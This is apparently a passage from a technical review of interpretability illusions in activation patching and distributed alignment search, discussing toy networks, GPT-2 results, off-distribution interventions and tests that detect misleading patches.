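*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny linear network to show how such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. The network turns a number x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant* because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects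 the output.

Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output for x = 5, although the patch left the third coordinate, which normally carries the signal, unchanged. The difference between the two inputs in the disconnected first coordinate determined how far the patch moved the activation, and the move changed the output through the dormant second coordinate.

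Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers read the signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier research had found that it contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction there that seemed to carry the signal. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed, with values above 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

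| Replaced part | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the effect persisted in all three tests. Makelov and colleagues counted a residual-stream direction as disconnected if it did not affect the queries of the three main heads that read the signal.

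The MLP had a direction with a stronger effect even after the weights were replaced with random matrices. We find this the most convincing evidence, because random weights cannot contain a mechanism that the model learned for the task.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The tiny network lends some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can put the illusory direction in the role of the direction that carries the signal, so the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would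 have to mix different components, such as MLP neurons and the residual stream. This answer seems reasonable if the question is which component performs the computation, but less so if the question is only what information a layer contains.

### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

The direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it (140.7% compared with 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Suppose a patch increases two coordinates by 1 each, and the score rises by 3 per unit of the first and falls by 2 per unit of the second. The whole patch raises the score by 1, but the first coordinate alone raises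 it by 3.

A training objective that rewards larger effects will tend to select such parts. In six small models on a sentiment task, patching a DAS direction just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of patching the whole activation. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it rewarded matching the effect of the whole activation. At some places inside the network, patching a DAS direction also had an effect where patching the whole activation had no significant one. A larger effect is therefore not by itself evidence that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly.

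### Activations outside the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions regularly produce unnatural activations. They compared natural activations with those produced by DAS, by SAE reconstructions and by adding the average difference between two groups. In each case, the produced activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differ from each other.

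Changing an activation in a direction that later layers ignore is harmless for most claims about what those layers compute. The change matters if it activates something that natural inputs leave off. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU neurons, in which the network assigns an input to class A if the neurons' outputs add up to more than zero. Natural activations from class A give totals of 0.25 or 0.5, always from the first or second neuron, while those from class B give zero. Adding the average difference between the classes to one activation from class B gives a total of 0.5, which is normal for class A, but all of it comes from the third neuron, which outputs zero for every natural input.

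When they move this activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, the total falls to zero. They take this as confirmation that the patch worked only by leaving the natural range. However, that mixture is the average of the two class A activations in the example, and the network does not assign this average to class A either. An activation between two natural activations of the same class is therefore not guaranteed to behave like either of them.

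The third neuron can also cause a problem that appears only in another context. In an extended version of the example, a number from the context can change the decision to a third class. The patched activation switches to this class once the number exceeds 0.75, while natural activations don't switch until it reaches at least 1.25. Testing the patch only at values up to 0.75 would not reveal the difference.

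Grant and colleagues suggest training interventions to stay closer to natural activations, and they did this in a Llama-based model without losing accuracy. They warn that staying closer does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. Liu and Chen (2026) provide strong evidence for this warning in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on all test prompts but could respond to interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions depended on them.

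The distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour did not identify the misleading patches. Its AUROC did not exceed 0.62 on any task. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it was between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because the misleading patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the sound ones did.

A test on later layers worked much better. Liu and Chen clamped each neuron in those layers to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82–1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but fell to 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

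### Changing behaviour and showing how the model works

A successful patch or steering vector shows that the downstream function gives a certain output at the activation the experimenter inserted. It does not show that the model reaches that output in the same way from the natural activations that real inputs produce. The experimenter needs to establish this to locate where the model represents language, but not just to make it write Chinese.

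Testing the second claim requires checking that natural activations differ along the part of the direction that later layers read. In GPT-2's layer 8 MLP, they differed mostly along the disconnected part. Patching the whole component is another useful check, but it can give a false negative if two real effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is possible but unlikely to be a general explanation, because it would have to occur in very many MLPs.

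It is unclear how often interventions mislead in ordinary models. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when DAS searched at the last token and could not use the main directions in which activations vary. That restriction makes misleading solutions more likely, so 30% is not an estimate for normal use. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia may miss pathways that keep every neuron within its natural range.

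Natural activations from English, Chinese and Greek documents each fell into their own basin, which gives the language-steering experiment some support. The steered activations thus appear to end up in a region that activations from real Chinese text also occupy. They may still produce Chinese characters through different neurons, and Liu and Chen's test on later layers could help to check this.
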